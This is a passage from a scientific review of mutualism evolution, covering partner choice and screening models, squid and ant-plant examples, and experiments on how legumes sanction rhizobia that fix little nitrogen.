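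When hosts choose and symbionts cannot, competition to be chosen pushes the symbionts to give away more and more. Suppose every symbiont receives the same amount from its host, gives a fraction *x* back and uses the rest to reproduce. The host fills a fraction *c* of its places by quality and the others at random. For the places it fills by quality, a symbiont's chance of being picked is proportional to *x* raised to the power *k*, so a higher *k* means stricter choice. If nearly all symbionts give *x*, the fitness of a rare strain that gives *y* is

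(1 − *y*) × [*c* × (*y*/*x*)^*k* + (1 − *c*)].

A strain that gives more keeps less for itself but gets into more hosts. These effects balance when symbionts give *ck*/(1 + *ck*) and keep 1/(1 + *ck*). A strain that gives nothing can enter only through the random places, but it keeps everything it receives there, so its fitness is 1 − *c*. If the host fills half of its places by quality, the results are:

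| Strictness, *k* | Fraction given to the host | Fitness of a cooperator | Fitness of a rare cheater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 67% | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Stricter choice makes cooperators give more, but once *k* passes 2, they keep so little that cheaters outreproduce them. In general, cheaters can invade when *k* × (1 − *c*) exceeds 1. The host can prevent this by filling fewer places at random. With 90% of places filled by quality and a *k* of 4, a cheater's fitness is 0.10, but cooperators keep only 22% of what they receive. If they could do better in the soil, selection would favour staying out of the host. Otherwise, their population might still shrink until a bad year wiped it out.

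A host that left its symbionts a larger share might help to prevent this, but it alone would be left with less. With horizontal transmission, the descendants of its symbionts would be just as available to every other host. This is another tragedy of the commons, in which hosts deplete the supply of good symbionts.

However, the relationship need not collapse. Cheaters that get in through the random places keep the symbiont population varied, so hosts continue to benefit from choosing. In simulations where hosts can evolve to be more or less choosy, cooperation persists under a wide range of conditions if choosing reduces a host's fitness only slightly, often alongside some cheaters or some hosts that do not choose. If choosing reduces fitness more, hosts may become less choosy while cheaters are rare, then choosier again after cheaters spread. If it reduces fitness too much, cooperation disappears.

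The argument also depends on each symbiont receiving a fixed amount of resources, so that whatever it gives the host reduces its own reproduction. If a host gave more to its more generous symbionts, they could have enough left to outreproduce cheaters, even if the host chose its partners strictly.

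## Signalling and screening of new partners

A legume has to admit rhizobia before it can tell how well they fix nitrogen. Economists call this a problem of hidden characteristics, and employers face it when they hire a stranger. *Let the Right One In* (Archetti, Úbeda and colleagues, 2011) separates it from the problem of hidden actions, which is how to keep a partner working once the relationship has begun. Before admission, the host has no information about a bacterium's quality. The bacterium is not aware of its quality either, but its behaviour can evolve to depend on it.

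### When a signal is honest

In signalling, a potential partner displays something that the host can detect, and the host accepts or rejects the partner on that basis. Suppose a place in a host is worth 5 units of fitness to any symbiont, and hosts accept only symbionts that make a certain compound. If making the compound uses up 2 units in a good partner and 7 in a poor one, a good partner gains 3 by signalling and a poor one would lose 2. Only good partners then make the compound, so the signal is honest. If making it uses up 2 units in both, both make it and the host cannot tell them apart. A signal that takes little fitness to make can also be honest if the process that produces it also produces the benefit to the host, because a poor partner then cannot make the signal without providing the benefit.

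Archetti and colleagues knew of only a few reports of costly, honest signals in mutualisms, all from pollination. They argue that many symbionts cannot display their quality in advance, and that hosts can manage without such displays.

### Setting an entry cost

In screening, the host first sets conditions that are worth meeting for good partners but not for poor ones, and each potential partner then enters or stays away. Economists developed the idea in the 1970s to explain insurance markets. An insurer cannot tell who drives carefully, but it can offer a cheap policy that leaves the customer to pay for small accidents, which appeals mainly to careful drivers.

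Archetti and colleagues illustrate screening with a game in which half of the potential symbionts are good and half are poor. A demanding host imposes an entry cost of 0.1 on good symbionts and 0.8 on poor ones. The symbionts' payoffs are:

| | Enter an undemanding host | Enter a demanding host | Live free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good symbiont | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Poor symbiont | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

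Good and poor symbionts both do best to enter an undemanding host. If the host is demanding, good symbionts enter and poor ones live free, even though the host has not identified which are which.

A host's payoff is 1 with a good symbiont, 0.4 with a poor one and 0.8 alone. If good and poor symbionts are equally common, an undemanding host averages 0.7, which is less than it would get alone. Making the demand lowers the host's payoff by 0.05, so a demanding host gets 0.95 when it meets a good symbiont. When it meets a poor one, it stays alone and gets 0.8, or 0.75 if the demand lowers its payoff in this case too. It therefore averages at least 0.85.

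Entering an undemanding host is worth 0.2 more than living free. A demanding host therefore screens out only poor symbionts if its demands reduce the value of entry by less than 0.2 for good symbionts and by more than 0.2 for poor ones. If the value of living free rose from 0.8 to 0.95, the advantage of entering an undemanding host would shrink to 0.05, and even good symbionts would stay out of the demanding one.

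Screening also requires the host to set its demand before the symbionts respond. If both moved at the same time, a host would do better to drop its demand, because it would save 0.05 whatever the symbionts did. Poor symbionts would then do best to enter. In nature, poor symbionts might respond to the demand by evolving to avoid the host, or they might die or lose to competitors when they try to enter.

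When a poor partner is better for the host than none, the host can offer two sets of terms and let partners sort themselves by choosing between them. Suppose half of the potential partners are good, each unit of effort is worth 2 units to the host, and an effort of *e* uses up *e*² units in a good partner and 2*e*² in a poor one. Living free is worth 0 to either. If the host could tell the partners apart, it would ask a good one for an effort of 1 in return for a reward of 1, and a poor one for an effort of 0.5 in return for a reward of 0.5. Because it can't, a good partner could take the terms meant for a poor one and gain 0.25 units.

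The host does best by making the easier terms less attractive, with an effort of 0.33 for a reward of 0.22, and raising the reward for full effort to 1.11. A good partner now gains 0.11 either way, so the slightest extra reward for full effort would make it choose full effort. Economists call this 0.11 an informational rent, which the host gives up because it cannot see a partner's quality. Offering both sets of terms benefits the host only if living alone is worth less than a third of a unit to it. Archetti and colleagues find a single set of terms easier to imagine in nature.

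### Squid and ant-plants

The main example is a bobtail squid that houses glowing bacteria, *Vibrio fischeri*, in a light organ. The light may hide the squid's shadow from predators. Glowing takes up about 20% of a bacterium's metabolic capacity, and mutants that do not glow grow faster in the laboratory. Even so, biologists have found only glowing strains in squid light organs.

The light organ contains enzymes that can turn oxygen into toxic compounds such as hydrogen peroxide. Luciferase, the bacterial enzyme that produces the light, uses up oxygen and so prevents these toxins from forming. Mutants that cannot glow normally are three to four times worse at colonising the squid. A bacterium cannot pass this test without producing light, because the same reaction provides both the light and the protection.

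However, the protection extends to neighbouring cells, so a dark bacterium among glowing ones could benefit without producing light. It is also unclear whether the toxins explain why dark strains have not evolved to colonise squid. To test this, Archetti and colleagues propose letting the bacteria evolve with squid that do not produce the toxins. If the toxins normally screen out dark strains, those strains should begin to colonise these squid.

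Ant-plants, which house and feed ants that defend them, may screen partners through competition among the ants. Archetti and colleagues cite a comparison of four Central American acacias. Two species provide plenty of food and housing, and at least 95% of their trees hold protective ants. The other two provide much less food and half as much housing, and parasitic ants that give no protection occupy 40–60% of their trees. When protective and parasitic ants settle on different parts of a tree of the first two species, the protected part grows faster, and the protective colony then grows larger and kills its rivals. In the other two species, patrolling ants do not increase leaf growth, so protective ants gain no such advantage.

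The comparison covers only four species, and the trees that offer ants less may also have stronger chemical defences. Protective ants have also replaced parasites more often on plants that produced more nectar early on, which fits the screening explanation better. But the ants also benefit from the growth of the part of the tree they protect, which is partner fidelity feedback, so screening is only part of what happens on these trees.

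The Peruvian tree *Cecropia pungara* may favour one ant species, *Pachycondyla luteola*, from the start. This ant suits the tree's shady habitat and occupies about 90% of the trees. The saplings sometimes produce food before they have any housing for ants, and only *Pachycondyla* queens gather food while founding a colony. Archetti and colleagues suggest that the early food helps these queens raise workers sooner and outcompete other species. This would explain why the ant occupies most of the trees, but they cite no experiment that removed the food to see whether other ants then became more common.

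### Microbiomes

Screening by competition could also work for hosts with many kinds of microbe. Leafcutter ants and their relatives grow a fungus for food and carry bacteria whose antibiotics protect it. The surrounding soil contains a huge variety of bacteria, most of which can't provide this protection. Scheuring and Yu (2012), in *How to assemble a beneficial microbiome in three easy steps*, propose that the ants provide abundant food and let the bacteria compete for it.

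In one model, antibiotic producers grow more slowly than other bacteria, and both have equal access to the host's food. The faster growers win when food is scarce, but when it is abundant, the producers can make enough antibiotic to suppress them, provided there are enough producers at the start. An ant colony could meet this condition by inheriting one antibiotic-producing strain, which would make it easier for other producer strains to join from the soil. Hosts that inherit no bacteria could meet it if producers arrived from the soil at a high enough rate.

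Consistent with the model, the ants have glands that appear to feed the bacteria, and strains from ant colonies attack one another in culture. A stronger test would be to vary the food supply and measure whether antibiotic producers become more common. The model also allows for cheaters that resist the antibiotics without making any. Scheuring and Yu expect these cheaters to coexist with producers without replacing them, because bacteria on a surface tend to live beside their own kind, so producers mostly protect other producers, and because a small amount of antibiotic already provides most of the benefit.

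Archetti and colleagues are more tentative about screening in the human gut. Milk is rich in lactose, and a gene that helps bacteria regulate lactose digestion also makes *Salmonella* less virulent, so milk might favour harmless strains. Other milk sugars feed a harmless bacterium found in infants. The researchers point out that this feeding would count as screening only if something prevented that bacterium from becoming harmful.

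### What a legume can detect at the root

The chemical signals that legumes and rhizobia exchange before infection determine which bacteria can enter which plants. *Determinants of Host Range Specificity in Legume-Rhizobia Symbiosis* (Walker, Lagunas and Gifford, 2020) describes clover rhizobia that had lost many of their symbiosis genes and could no longer form nodules on clover. Adding the signalling genes of alfalfa rhizobia was enough to let these bacteria enter alfalfa roots and form nodules there, even though they fixed no nitrogen.

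Roots also release antimicrobial compounds, and when rhizobia begin to infect them, they produce toxins like those in the squid's light organ. These chemicals could screen rhizobia by making it harder to enter the root. But they would favour good nitrogen fixers only if the strains that tolerate them best also tend to fix nitrogen well. One soybean compound, for example, is toxic even to soybean's own rhizobia unless they have first encountered other compounds that soybean makes. That favours bacteria adapted to soybean, whether or not they fix nitrogen well.

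Westhoek, Field and colleagues (2017), in *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis*, tested whether peas can keep out bacteria that fix no nitrogen. They made a non-fixing version of a fixing strain by disabling a single gene. Marker genes let them stain the nodules of one version magenta and the other blue, and they swapped the colours on half the plants to check that the markers did not affect the result. They gave peas the fixing and non-fixing versions in ratios of 1:10, 1:1 and 10:1, with 14 plants per ratio, and gave seven other plants only water.

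After three weeks, the inoculated plants had an average of 183 nodules. If the peas had no preference, the percentage of nodules containing the fixing strain should rise one for one with its percentage in the mixture. The slope was 0.99, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.95 to 1.02, so the peas showed no sign of choosing. Choosing the fixing strain would have benefited them, since in a separate experiment the shoots of plants that had only that strain weighed 0.68 grams after five weeks, compared with 0.32 grams for plants that had only the mutant.

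The peas did respond to the bacteria in two other ways, both of which depend on what happens after the bacteria have entered. Plants given mostly fixing bacteria formed about 72 fewer nodules than plants given mostly mutants, probably because working nodules suppress new ones. Within each plant, nodules containing the mutant also stayed smaller.

Rhizobia switch on their nitrogen-fixation genes only once they are inside the plant, and they signal with different genes. Westhoek and colleagues argue that this makes a plant's choice of partners at the root unreliable in the long run. Mutations in many genes can stop fixation, and the plant would need a new way to detect each one. The bacteria also go through many more generations than the plant.

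### Why wild strains give a different result

The experiment with 28 pairs of wild strains in *Hosts winnow symbionts with multiple layers of absolute and conditional discrimination mechanisms* seems to contradict this. Strains that helped the plant more formed a larger share of the nodules when two strains competed, and they also formed more nodules when each was the only strain on a plant. Differences in the strains' growth rates in culture did not explain the pattern.

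Both results can be right. In these wild rhizobia, many of the genes for signalling and fixation lie close together, so bacteria tend to inherit them together. A plant that favours certain signals may therefore admit better fixers on average. The pea experiment broke that link by disabling fixation and leaving the signals intact. A new cheater could arise by the same kind of mutation, and the plant could not use its signals to exclude it, even if those signals predict fixation in established strains.

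Competition among the wild strains might also have determined which ones formed nodules. Strains differ in how well they swim, attach to roots and poison their rivals, and Westhoek and colleagues note that poor fixers sometimes form more nodules as a result. If conditions at the root consistently gave good fixers the advantage, the plant would be screening. The experiment with wild strains could not distinguish screening from a plant's response to signals.

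### How poor partners persist

Wild populations of symbionts vary in quality, even though poor partners should disappear if hosts consistently favour better ones. *Sanctions, partner recognition, and variation in mutualism* (Yoder and Tiffin, 2017) offers an explanation using a model in which one gene determines a symbiont's signal and another determines whether it cooperates. In the host, one gene determines which symbionts it recognises and another determines whether it can sanction those that do not cooperate.

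In *New paper*, Yoder summarises the results of three models of how hosts respond to symbionts. When hosts could only sanction, poor symbionts disappeared and no variation remained. When hosts could only respond to signals, poor symbionts took over, as expected if they can carry the same signals as good ones. When hosts could do both, sanctions prevented a takeover, while the continuing evolution of signals and recognition maintained variation. Simulations of populations with geographic structure supported these results.

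The combined model tended towards conditions in which hosts could accept symbionts without assessing them first, because incentives inside the host favoured cooperation. Poor rhizobia in the soil are therefore weak evidence that legumes cannot penalise them.

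## Host sanctions in legumes

Peas cannot keep non-fixing rhizobia out of their roots, but they may be able to impose sanctions once the bacteria are inside, lowering the fitness of those that fix little nitrogen. To demonstrate a sanction, researchers have to change how much nitrogen the bacteria fix, hold everything else constant and measure how well the bacteria reproduce. Many experiments measure nodule size instead, which is easier, but a small nodule affects the evolution of rhizobia only if fewer or weaker bacteria come out of it.

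### Penalising a whole nodule

In 2002, West and colleagues explained why a plant would not need to identify individual bacteria. A nodule usually grows from an infection by a single cell, so most of the millions of bacteria inside it are copies of one another. On a plant with ten strains, relatedness may be only 0.1 across the root system but close to 1 inside one nodule. If the plant cuts supplies to a nodule that fixes little nitrogen, the loss falls on the strain responsible.

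In the ten-strain example, a lone strain that withholds nitrogen nets 4.5 units while its neighbours net 3.5. If each strain has its own nodules and the plant halves what it supplies to nodules that fix no nitrogen, the withholding strain gets 2.25 units, which is less than its neighbours get and less than the 4 it would have netted by contributing. The argument is weaker when two strains share a nodule, because a strain that fixes nitrogen well would share the penalty.

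### Replacing nitrogen with argon

Kiers, Rousseau, West and Denison published the first experimental test of host sanctions in 2003, using soybeans. They used a single strain that normally fixes nitrogen and changed the air around the nodules, because a fixing and a non-fixing strain might also have differed in how fast they grew or how well they infected roots. Control nodules were kept in 80% nitrogen and 20% oxygen. For the other nodules, the nitrogen was replaced with argon, an inert gas, leaving about 0.03% nitrogen. The bacterial enzyme that fixes nitrogen works at half its maximum rate when the air contains about 3% nitrogen, so at 0.03% it fixes about 1% of the normal amount.

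Gas also let the researchers choose which part of a plant stopped receiving fixed nitrogen, and when. They did this at three scales:

| Scale | Comparison | Sample | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plant | One plant in air, another in argon | 11 pairs | Three months after planting |
| Half a root system | Two halves of one plant's roots | 12 plants | Five weeks after transplanting |
| Single nodule | Two nodules of equal size on one plant | 6 experiments | After 10 days of gas |

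At all three scales, nodules in argon had fewer living rhizobia, and preventing fixation cut the bacteria's reproductive success by about half. About twice as many bacteria escaped into the surrounding sand or water from fixing nodules as from non-fixing ones. Bacteria that had fixed nitrogen also survived better during five months in sterile sand.

The whole-plant result is weak evidence of a sanction, because a plant that gets no nitrogen grows badly and has less to give any of its bacteria. The other two experiments avoid this problem because the fixing and non-fixing nodules were on the same plant. In both experiments, the non-fixing nodules weighed less, and in the single-nodule experiment they also contained fewer bacteria per gram.

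Bacteria in argon might have multiplied less because they were short of nitrogen themselves. Kiers and her co-authors considered this unlikely. Plants supply much of the nitrogen that nodules need to grow, and bacteroids in normal air fix enough to double their own nitrogen content in less than an hour. Even at 1% of that rate, the bacteria in argon would have fixed enough in ten days to quadruple their numbers.

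The argon treatment differed from real cheating because the nitrogen-fixing enzyme keeps using energy when it has no nitrogen, producing hydrogen instead. The bacteria in argon therefore may not have saved the resources that a true cheater would save. A cheater that could spend those resources on reproduction might lose less than half of its offspring.

### The oxygen supply

Bacteroids need a little oxygen to release energy from the plant's carbon. A barrier keeps oxygen scarce inside the nodule by limiting how fast it enters, and the plant can change the barrier's permeability. Leghaemoglobin, a red protein similar to the haemoglobin in blood, carries oxygen to the bacteroids. It changes colour when it binds oxygen, so the researchers could measure oxygen in an intact nodule by shining light through it.

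Within 48 hours of the switch to argon, the nodules contained less oxygen and their barriers were less permeable to it. This suggests that the plant was restricting oxygen. If it had instead cut the sugar supply enough to slow the bacteria's respiration, the bacteria would have used less oxygen and the level inside would have risen. Non-fixing nodules also respired about as fast as fixing ones when both had plenty of oxygen, so they did not seem to be shorter of fuel.

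The drop in permeability also does not look like a general reaction to nitrogen shortage, since nodules become more permeable to oxygen when the soil contains less nitrogen. Other researchers have objected that argon itself lowers permeability, but argon is chemically inert, so the loss of fixation is a more likely cause. The fall in oxygen could then be part of how the plant penalises the nodule, though it need not have evolved for that purpose.

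### When bacteroids leave no descendants

Pea bacteroids cannot reproduce, so a sanction in peas must affect the undifferentiated bacteria in the same nodule to reduce a strain's fitness. Oono, Anderson and Denison showed in 2011 that in both pea and alfalfa, these undifferentiated bacteria had lower fitness when the bacteroids in their nodule failed to fix nitrogen. The two usually belong to the same strain, so a strain leaves fewer descendants when its bacteroids do not fix nitrogen.

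The penalty may take weeks to reach the undifferentiated bacteria, which are the ones that can leave descendants. Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues (2026), in *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia*, counted the cells in pea nodules after 28 days. The plants had a strain that fixes nitrogen at a reduced rate, paired with either a better strain or a non-fixing one. Nodules of the reduced-rate strain had about 4 million fewer bacteroids each when it was paired with the better strain than when it was paired with the non-fixing one. They had no fewer undifferentiated bacteria, but these were smaller, which suggests that they were starving. In an earlier experiment with the same strains, the number of living bacteria in sanctioned nodules had fallen sharply by day 56. A small pea nodule at 28 days is therefore evidence that the plant has responded, but not yet that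 the strain will leave fewer descendants.

### Soybeans that showed no sanction

Marco, Pérez-Arnedo and colleagues (2009), in *A mechanistic molecular test of the plant-sanction hypothesis in legume–rhizobia mutualism*, got a different result in soybean. They grew plants of two varieties with their roots split between two tubes. One tube contained the bacterial strain that Kiers and her co-authors had used, and the other contained a mutant of that strain that could not fix nitrogen. After three and five weeks, the mutant's nodules contained about as many living bacteria per unit weight as the fixing strain's nodules. A gene that becomes active in ageing nodules was also no more active in the mutant's nodules than in the fixing strain's.

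The mutant did worse on plants that had no other strain, but those plants were starving and died about six weeks after the researchers added the bacteria. Marco and colleagues suggest that a plant may lose little by hosting some non-fixing bacteria if it gets enough nitrogen from the rest. They also cite a 2009 study by Heath and Tiffin that found no evidence of sanctions against less efficient strains in barrel medic, a small relative of alfalfa.

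Their soybean experiment could easily have missed a sanction. Each comparison used only six to ten nodules per strain, so even a considerable difference might not have been statistically significant. The researchers also picked well-developed nodules of similar size and divided the number of bacteria by nodule weight. If the plant penalised the mutant by stunting its nodules, these choices would have removed much of the effect. Even among the selected nodules, the mutant's were about 12% lighter on average.

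These choices do not fully explain the disagreement, because the argon experiment found fewer bacteria per gram of nodule after only ten days. The two studies also used different soybean varieties and different methods of stopping fixation. The later pea experiments also used mutants and found clear responses, so sanctions are not limited to argon experiments. It is less certain whether all soybean varieties impose sanctions.

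### Strains that fix some nitrogen

Strains that fix no nitrogen are an easy test of a host's ability to respond, but a mutation may reduce fixation by only a fifth or a half. Such a strain could spread if plants penalised only the worst partners. In *Measured sanctions*, Kiers, Rousseau and Denison (2006) adjusted the nitrogen in the air so that soybean rhizobia fixed about 1%, 17%, 33%, 50% or 100% of their potential. The rhizobia's fitness rose with the amount they fixed, which suggests that the plants varied the penalty with the amount fixed. The penalty was also harsher when the plants had nitrate from another source.

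A graded penalty can still fail to favour full cooperation. Suppose a strain fixes a fraction *f* of its potential, full fixation uses up a fraction *c* of a nodule's resources, and the plant cuts its supplies to a nodule that fixes nothing by a fraction *s*. If the cut shrinks steadily as fixation increases, the strain's reproduction is

[1 − *s*(1 − *f*)] × (1 − *cf*).

With a maximum cut of one half, the results for two values of *c* are:

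| Fraction of potential fixed | Reproduction if full fixation uses 20% of resources | Reproduction if full fixation uses 40% of resources |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

If full fixation uses 20% of a nodule's resources, the best fixer reproduces most, but if it uses 40%, a strain that fixes three quarters of its potential reproduces slightly more than one that fixes all it can. A complete non-fixer still reproduces least. A sanction can therefore eliminate non-fixers without eliminating mediocre strains. To prevent this, the penalty for fixing slightly less has to outweigh the benefit of the resources saved.

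Oono, Muller and colleagues (2020), in *How do less‐expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?*, make the same general point about sensitivity. They also note that a plant could affect a mediocre strain in two ways: by limiting nodule growth, and so the number of bacteria, or by limiting how much carbon each bacterium stores, which cell counts would not detect.

### Conditional sanctioning

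A plant might compare each nodule with a fixed standard or with its other nodules. In 2021, Westhoek and colleagues at Oxford tested these possibilities using three versions of a rhizobial strain that nodulates peas. One fixed nitrogen normally, one fixed it more slowly and one did not fix it at all. Apart from identifying markers, the three were otherwise genetically identical.

The intermediate strain's nodules grew large and healthy when the plant's only other partner was the non-fixer, but stayed small and white on plants that also had the normal strain. Because the bacteria were the same in both cases, an absolute standard cannot explain the difference. The researchers called this conditional sanctioning, which means penalising a symbiont for doing worse than the others present. The plant sent less carbon to the penalised nodules even before they differed in size, and these nodules later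 contained fewer living bacteria.

Peas also respond more strongly to a strain that fixes no nitrogen when a fixing strain is present. *Managing Friends and Foes* describes an experiment with more than 13,000 nodules on wild and domesticated peas. On plants with only one strain, the fixing strain's nodules were 21% larger than the non-fixing strain's. On plants with both, the fixing strain's nodules were 35% larger than on single-strain plants and the non-fixing strain's were 20% smaller, which made the fixing strain's nodules about twice the size of the others.

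Estimates of how much nitrogen the Oxford group's intermediate strain fixes differ. Underwood and colleagues put it at about 30% of the normal rate, citing measurements from 2021. Underwood and Poole (2026), in *Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential*, measured about 43%, although their introduction gives the difference from the normal strain as roughly 50%. Both 2026 papers list the same intermediate strain, so the discrepancy probably comes from the measurements. Researchers estimate fixation indirectly, by giving plants acetylene and measuring how fast the nitrogen-fixing enzyme converts it into ethylene. A range of 30–43% is a reasonable summary, but 43% is the better figure for Underwood and Poole's experiments because they measured their other strains in the same way.

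### How fine the comparison is

Underwood and Poole added a fourth strain, which fixed about 67% of the normal amount. They gave peas either one strain or a pair and measured the five largest nodules of each strain after 28 days. The results, compared with the size of a strain's nodules when it was alone on the plant, were:

| Strain (share of normal fixation) | With the 100% strain | With the 67% strain | With the 43% strain |
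|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | – | No significant change | No significant change |
| 67% | Smaller | – | No significant change |
| 43% | Smaller | Smaller | – |

In each pair, only the worse strain had smaller nodules. The strain that fixed 67% of the normal amount of nitrogen was penalised beside the normal strain but not beside the 43% strain, which fits conditional sanctioning well. The peas responded to gaps as small as 24 percentage points. Many mutations could have smaller effects, and the experiment does not show whether a strain that fixes 95% of the normal amount would escape sanctions.

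Unlike in *Managing Friends and Foes*, the normal strain's nodules did not grow larger when it was paired with strains that fixed less nitrogen. The results may differ because Underwood and Poole used partner strains that still fixed some nitrogen and measured only the largest nodules.

### Comparing nodules across the whole plant

If a plant compared only neighbouring nodules, a poor strain could escape sanctions by forming nodules in clusters. Underwood and Poole tested this by dividing each plant's roots between two pots. Some plants had the normal strain in one pot and the 43% strain in the other, while others had both strains in both pots.

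If the plant compared only nearby nodules, the 43% strain's nodules should have grown larger when they had a pot to themselves. They did not grow significantly larger, and the difference in size between the two strains' nodules was almost the same whether or not the strains shared a pot. Some signal must therefore reach nodules from distant parts of the root system. There could also be a weaker local effect, up to nearly half as large as the difference between the strains, within the experiment's statistical uncertainty.

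Underwood and Poole suggest that the plant might respond to its overall supply of nitrogen and carbon, and cut off nodules whose output falls below a level set by that supply. The plant would not need to compare nodules directly, because good nodules elsewhere would raise the level and a previously acceptable nodule would fall short. Underwood and Poole propose the plant hormone abscisic acid as a possible signal, but nobody has yet tested whether peas that make little of it still impose sanctions.

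They also consider a simpler explanation, that nodules that fix more nitrogen use more energy and so draw in more carbon. They think this is unlikely, because a strain that used a lot of energy for its own reproduction would then draw in more carbon too.

### Leniency when poor fixers dominate

A plant that cut off every poor nodule could starve if it had few good ones. West, Kiers and Denison asked in 2002 when a host should tolerate less beneficial partners. To see how peas respond, Underwood and Poole gave them the normal strain and the 43% strain in ratios from 1:9 to 9:1. The strains formed nodules almost exactly in proportion to their numbers in the mixture, as expected if peas cannot choose between them at the root.

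The 43% strain's nodules were larger on plants where it occupied a larger share of the nodules. That share accounted for 73% of the variation in their size from plant to plant. The normal strain's nodules were about the same size on all the plants.

A plant could produce this pattern by supplying its best nodules first and using the others only to make up any shortfall. Suppose a plant has 100 nodules and needs 50 units of nitrogen. With full supplies, a good nodule provides 1 unit and a poor one 0.43. With 50 good nodules, the plant does not need the poor ones. With 30 good nodules, it needs 20 more units from the other 70, which could provide 30.1, so they must work at about two thirds of capacity. With only 10 good nodules, the plant needs everything the other 90 can provide.

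Underwood and Poole conclude that a poor strain can escape sanctions if it occupies most of the nodules. Their data support a slightly weaker claim. Even when the 43% strain dominated, its nodules were almost, but not quite, as large as the normal strain's, so a small disadvantage may remain.

Leniency makes sanctions better at keeping a poor strain rare than at removing one that is already common. A newly arisen poor fixer has few nodules, nearly all on plants with better partners, so it receives the full penalty. If it became common anyway, for example because it competed well at the root, the penalty would shrink. For the same reason, when farmers add a good strain to their soil, the plants may not penalise the resident bacteria much unless the new strain forms enough nodules.

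### Inside a sanctioned nodule

Chen, Raisin and colleagues (2025), in *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula*, examined the molecules in nodules of barrel medic. They stopped nitrogen fixation in two ways, with mutant bacteria that lacked part of the nitrogen-fixing enzyme and with normal bacteria in argon. In a third treatment, they gave plants with normal bacteria a large dose of nitrogen fertiliser, which also makes legumes shut down nodules. Only the plants in the first two treatments were short of nitrogen, so changes common to all three were unlikely to result from nitrogen shortage alone.

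Nodules in all three treatments were pale because they had less leghaemoglobin, which probably reduced the bacteria's oxygen supply. They also contained fewer of the peptides that turn rhizobia into bacteroids. Sugar levels fell. Levels of succinic acid, one of the carbon compounds that feed bacteroids, also fell, although the drop in argon was not statistically significant. Starch built up in the mutant's nodules, which suggests that the plant was storing carbon there instead of passing it to the bacteria.

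Carbon and oxygen may therefore both play a part in sanctions. In the soybean experiment, oxygen fell early without signs of a carbon shortage, whereas the Oxford group's peas cut the carbon supply before nodules differed in size. Species may differ in which one they restrict first, but no experiment has yet tracked both closely enough in the same plants to tell.

The plants also responded to the bacteria more as they would to an infection. Healthy nodules suppress many of the defences found in ordinary roots. Chen and colleagues identified 117 plant proteins, many involved in defence, that are normally scarce in nodules but became more common in most of their comparisons. Another 176 proteins that are normally abundant in nodules became scarcer. RIN4, a protein that regulates immunity, also gained a phosphate group at a position where the same change makes thale cress more resistant to disease.

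Even so, most of the bacteria seemed to be alive. They made less of the machinery for fixing nitrogen and more proteins for taking up sugar, moving and dividing, as free-living rhizobia do. Chen and colleagues found no clear evidence that the defences killed the bacteria, and think the nodule more likely restricts their growth. Markers of ageing increased, whereas the one that Marco and colleagues measured in soybean did not.

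These results are better evidence of how a nodule shuts down than of how a plant penalises a cheater. Each plant had only one kind of bacteria, so it had no better partner to favour, and the researchers did not measure how many descendants the bacteria left. The fertilised plants also shut down nodules whose bacteria had been fixing nitrogen normally, which is not a sanction in the strict sense because those bacteria had not contributed less than others.

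How the plant detects poor fixation remains unknown. One candidate signal is glutamine, an amino acid that the plant makes from the ammonia it receives. Glutamine was scarce in non-fixing nodules, as this idea predicts, but abundant in the fertilised plants, which also shut down their nodules. Low glutamine therefore cannot be the only trigger, unless fertiliser and poor fixation cause shutdown by different routes.

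## Mixed infections and hosts that cannot tell who contributed

A sanction favours cooperation only if it falls on the partner that withheld its contribution. When a nodule contains more than one strain, a plant that responds only to the nodule's total output penalises the strains that fix nitrogen along with those that do not. The same problem can arise wherever a host deals with its partners in groups. Jandér, Herre and Simms (2012), in *Precision of host sanctions in the fig tree–fig wasp mutualism*, use the word "module" for a part of the host, such as a nodule or a flower, that can hold several partners. A sanction on a whole module affects only the cheater if no other partner is in it.

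### How sharing dilutes a penalty

Suppose again that a plant cuts supplies to a nodule in proportion to its lost fixation, up to half for a nodule that fixes nothing, and that full fixation uses 20% of a strain's resources. One non-fixing strain shares a nodule equally with strains that fix all they can. With two strains in total, the nodule's output falls by 50%, so the plant cuts supplies by 25%. With ten, output falls by 10% and the plant cuts supplies by 5%. The table shows each strain's reproduction per unit of space it occupies, where 1 is the reproduction of a strain that receives full supplies and fixes nothing.

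| Strains in the nodule | Cut in supplies | Non-fixing strain | Each fixing neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | – |
| 2 | 25% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 17% | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 5% | 0.95 | 0.76 |

The non-fixer always does better than its neighbours in the nodule, because the plant penalises them all equally and only the neighbours use resources on fixation. A fixing strain alone in a nodule reproduces at 0.80. The non-fixer does worse than that if it shares a nodule with one fixing strain, but better if it shares with two or more. If the plant could penalise strains separately, the non-fixer would stay at 0.50 and its neighbours at 0.80, however many neighbours there were.

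Whether a non-fixer outreproduces a fixing strain depends on how often it shares nodules. If fixation uses up 40% of a strain's resources, a fixing strain alone in a nodule reproduces at 0.60. A non-fixer gets 0.50 in its own nodules and 0.75 in nodules it shares with one fixing strain, so it reproduces more than the fixing strain once more than 40% of the space it occupies is in shared nodules. A plant might also not cut resources to a nodule with half the normal output, much as peas are lenient when poor fixers dominate the roots. The non-fixer would then get 1.00 in shared nodules, and the threshold would fall to 20%.

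### Two strains in one pea nodule

Each infected plant cell in a mixed nodule contains only one strain, and the strains tend to occupy separate sectors, so a plant could in principle starve some cells and feed others. Underwood and colleagues tested whether peas do this, using the normal strain and the mutant that fixes no nitrogen, one carrying a red fluorescent protein and the other a green one. After 28 days, they crushed 21 mixed nodules from seven plants and ran the contents through a flow cytometer, which shines lasers on passing cells and records their colour and size.

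The two strains did not differ significantly in their number of bacteroids, or in the size of their undifferentiated bacteria, which shrink when they starve. A week later, some mixed nodules still looked healthy under the microscope. In others, plant cells had lost their round shape or burst, and this was as likely in cells containing the fixing strain as in cells containing the mutant.

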